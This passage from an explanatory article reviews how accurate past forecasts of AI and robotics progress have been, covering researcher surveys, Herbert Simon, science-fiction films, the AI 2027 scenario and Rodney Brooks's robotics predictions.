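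AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave median forecasts of 2027 for robots driving a truck, 2031 for working in a shop and 2053 for surgery. They also expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. If Erdil is right about 2027, the laundry forecast was five years too early, while the same community's forecast for famous mathematics problems was decades too late.

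An intelligence explosion could make all these dates obsolete. Robots learn slowly partly because there is so little robot data. If Kokotajlo is right that AI's need for data will disappear, that would remove one of the main obstacles. AI researchers might also design better hands. But someone would still have to build factories, test the robots near people and find out whether the fingers last for a year, and greater intelligence can only partly shorten each of these steps.

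### How good were earlier predictions?

Early enthusiasts were wrong by decades about when machines would match human abilities. In a 1965 book, Herbert Simon repeated his prediction that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, or by 1985. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years late. The theorem took even longer, unless one counts minor results from the 1990s.

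Several films also dated intelligent machines too early. In *2001*, HAL becomes operational in January 1992, seven years after the deadline set by Simon, one of the field's founders. Skynet becomes self-aware in August 1997, and *Blade Runner* has replicants in 2019. *Star Trek* seems to have erred in the other direction. Its android Data begins life in the 2330s, and a machine that can do his desk work now seems likely to exist about three centuries earlier, though a body like his may take longer.

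Sceptics have made errors as large as Simon's. Steve Shwartz's estimate that understanding human thought would take "hundreds — maybe thousands — of years" was a poor guide to when AGI might come. Such a forecast is also safe to make, since nobody can check it within a lifetime.

Surveyed researchers did better for a while. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the milestone forecasts from an earlier survey and found that six were too early and six too late, mostly by a small margin. But when Todd compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026, he found that almost everyone had expected too little progress, particularly superforecasters, the people with the best records on political events. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% by September 2026.

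Todd also found that the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, marking four of the five predictions it had settled by September as missed. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, and five is a tiny sample. But its results are compatible with Todd's, because a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss.

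The AI Futures Project has a mixed record. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The forecasters considered that the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. The scenario was therefore too fast, but much closer than most forecasts from that time. According to FutureSearch, several of the scenario's authors moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. Given these revisions, their latest dates will probably change again.

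Brooks has predicted progress in robotics well, partly because of how he worded his predictions. "Not before 2030" can be wrong only if the thing happens early, and robots have usually been late. His clearest mistake was predicting that no driverless taxi service would carry passengers between arbitrary points in a major American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024. Passengers sometimes have to walk a short way to meet the car, as they do with human drivers.
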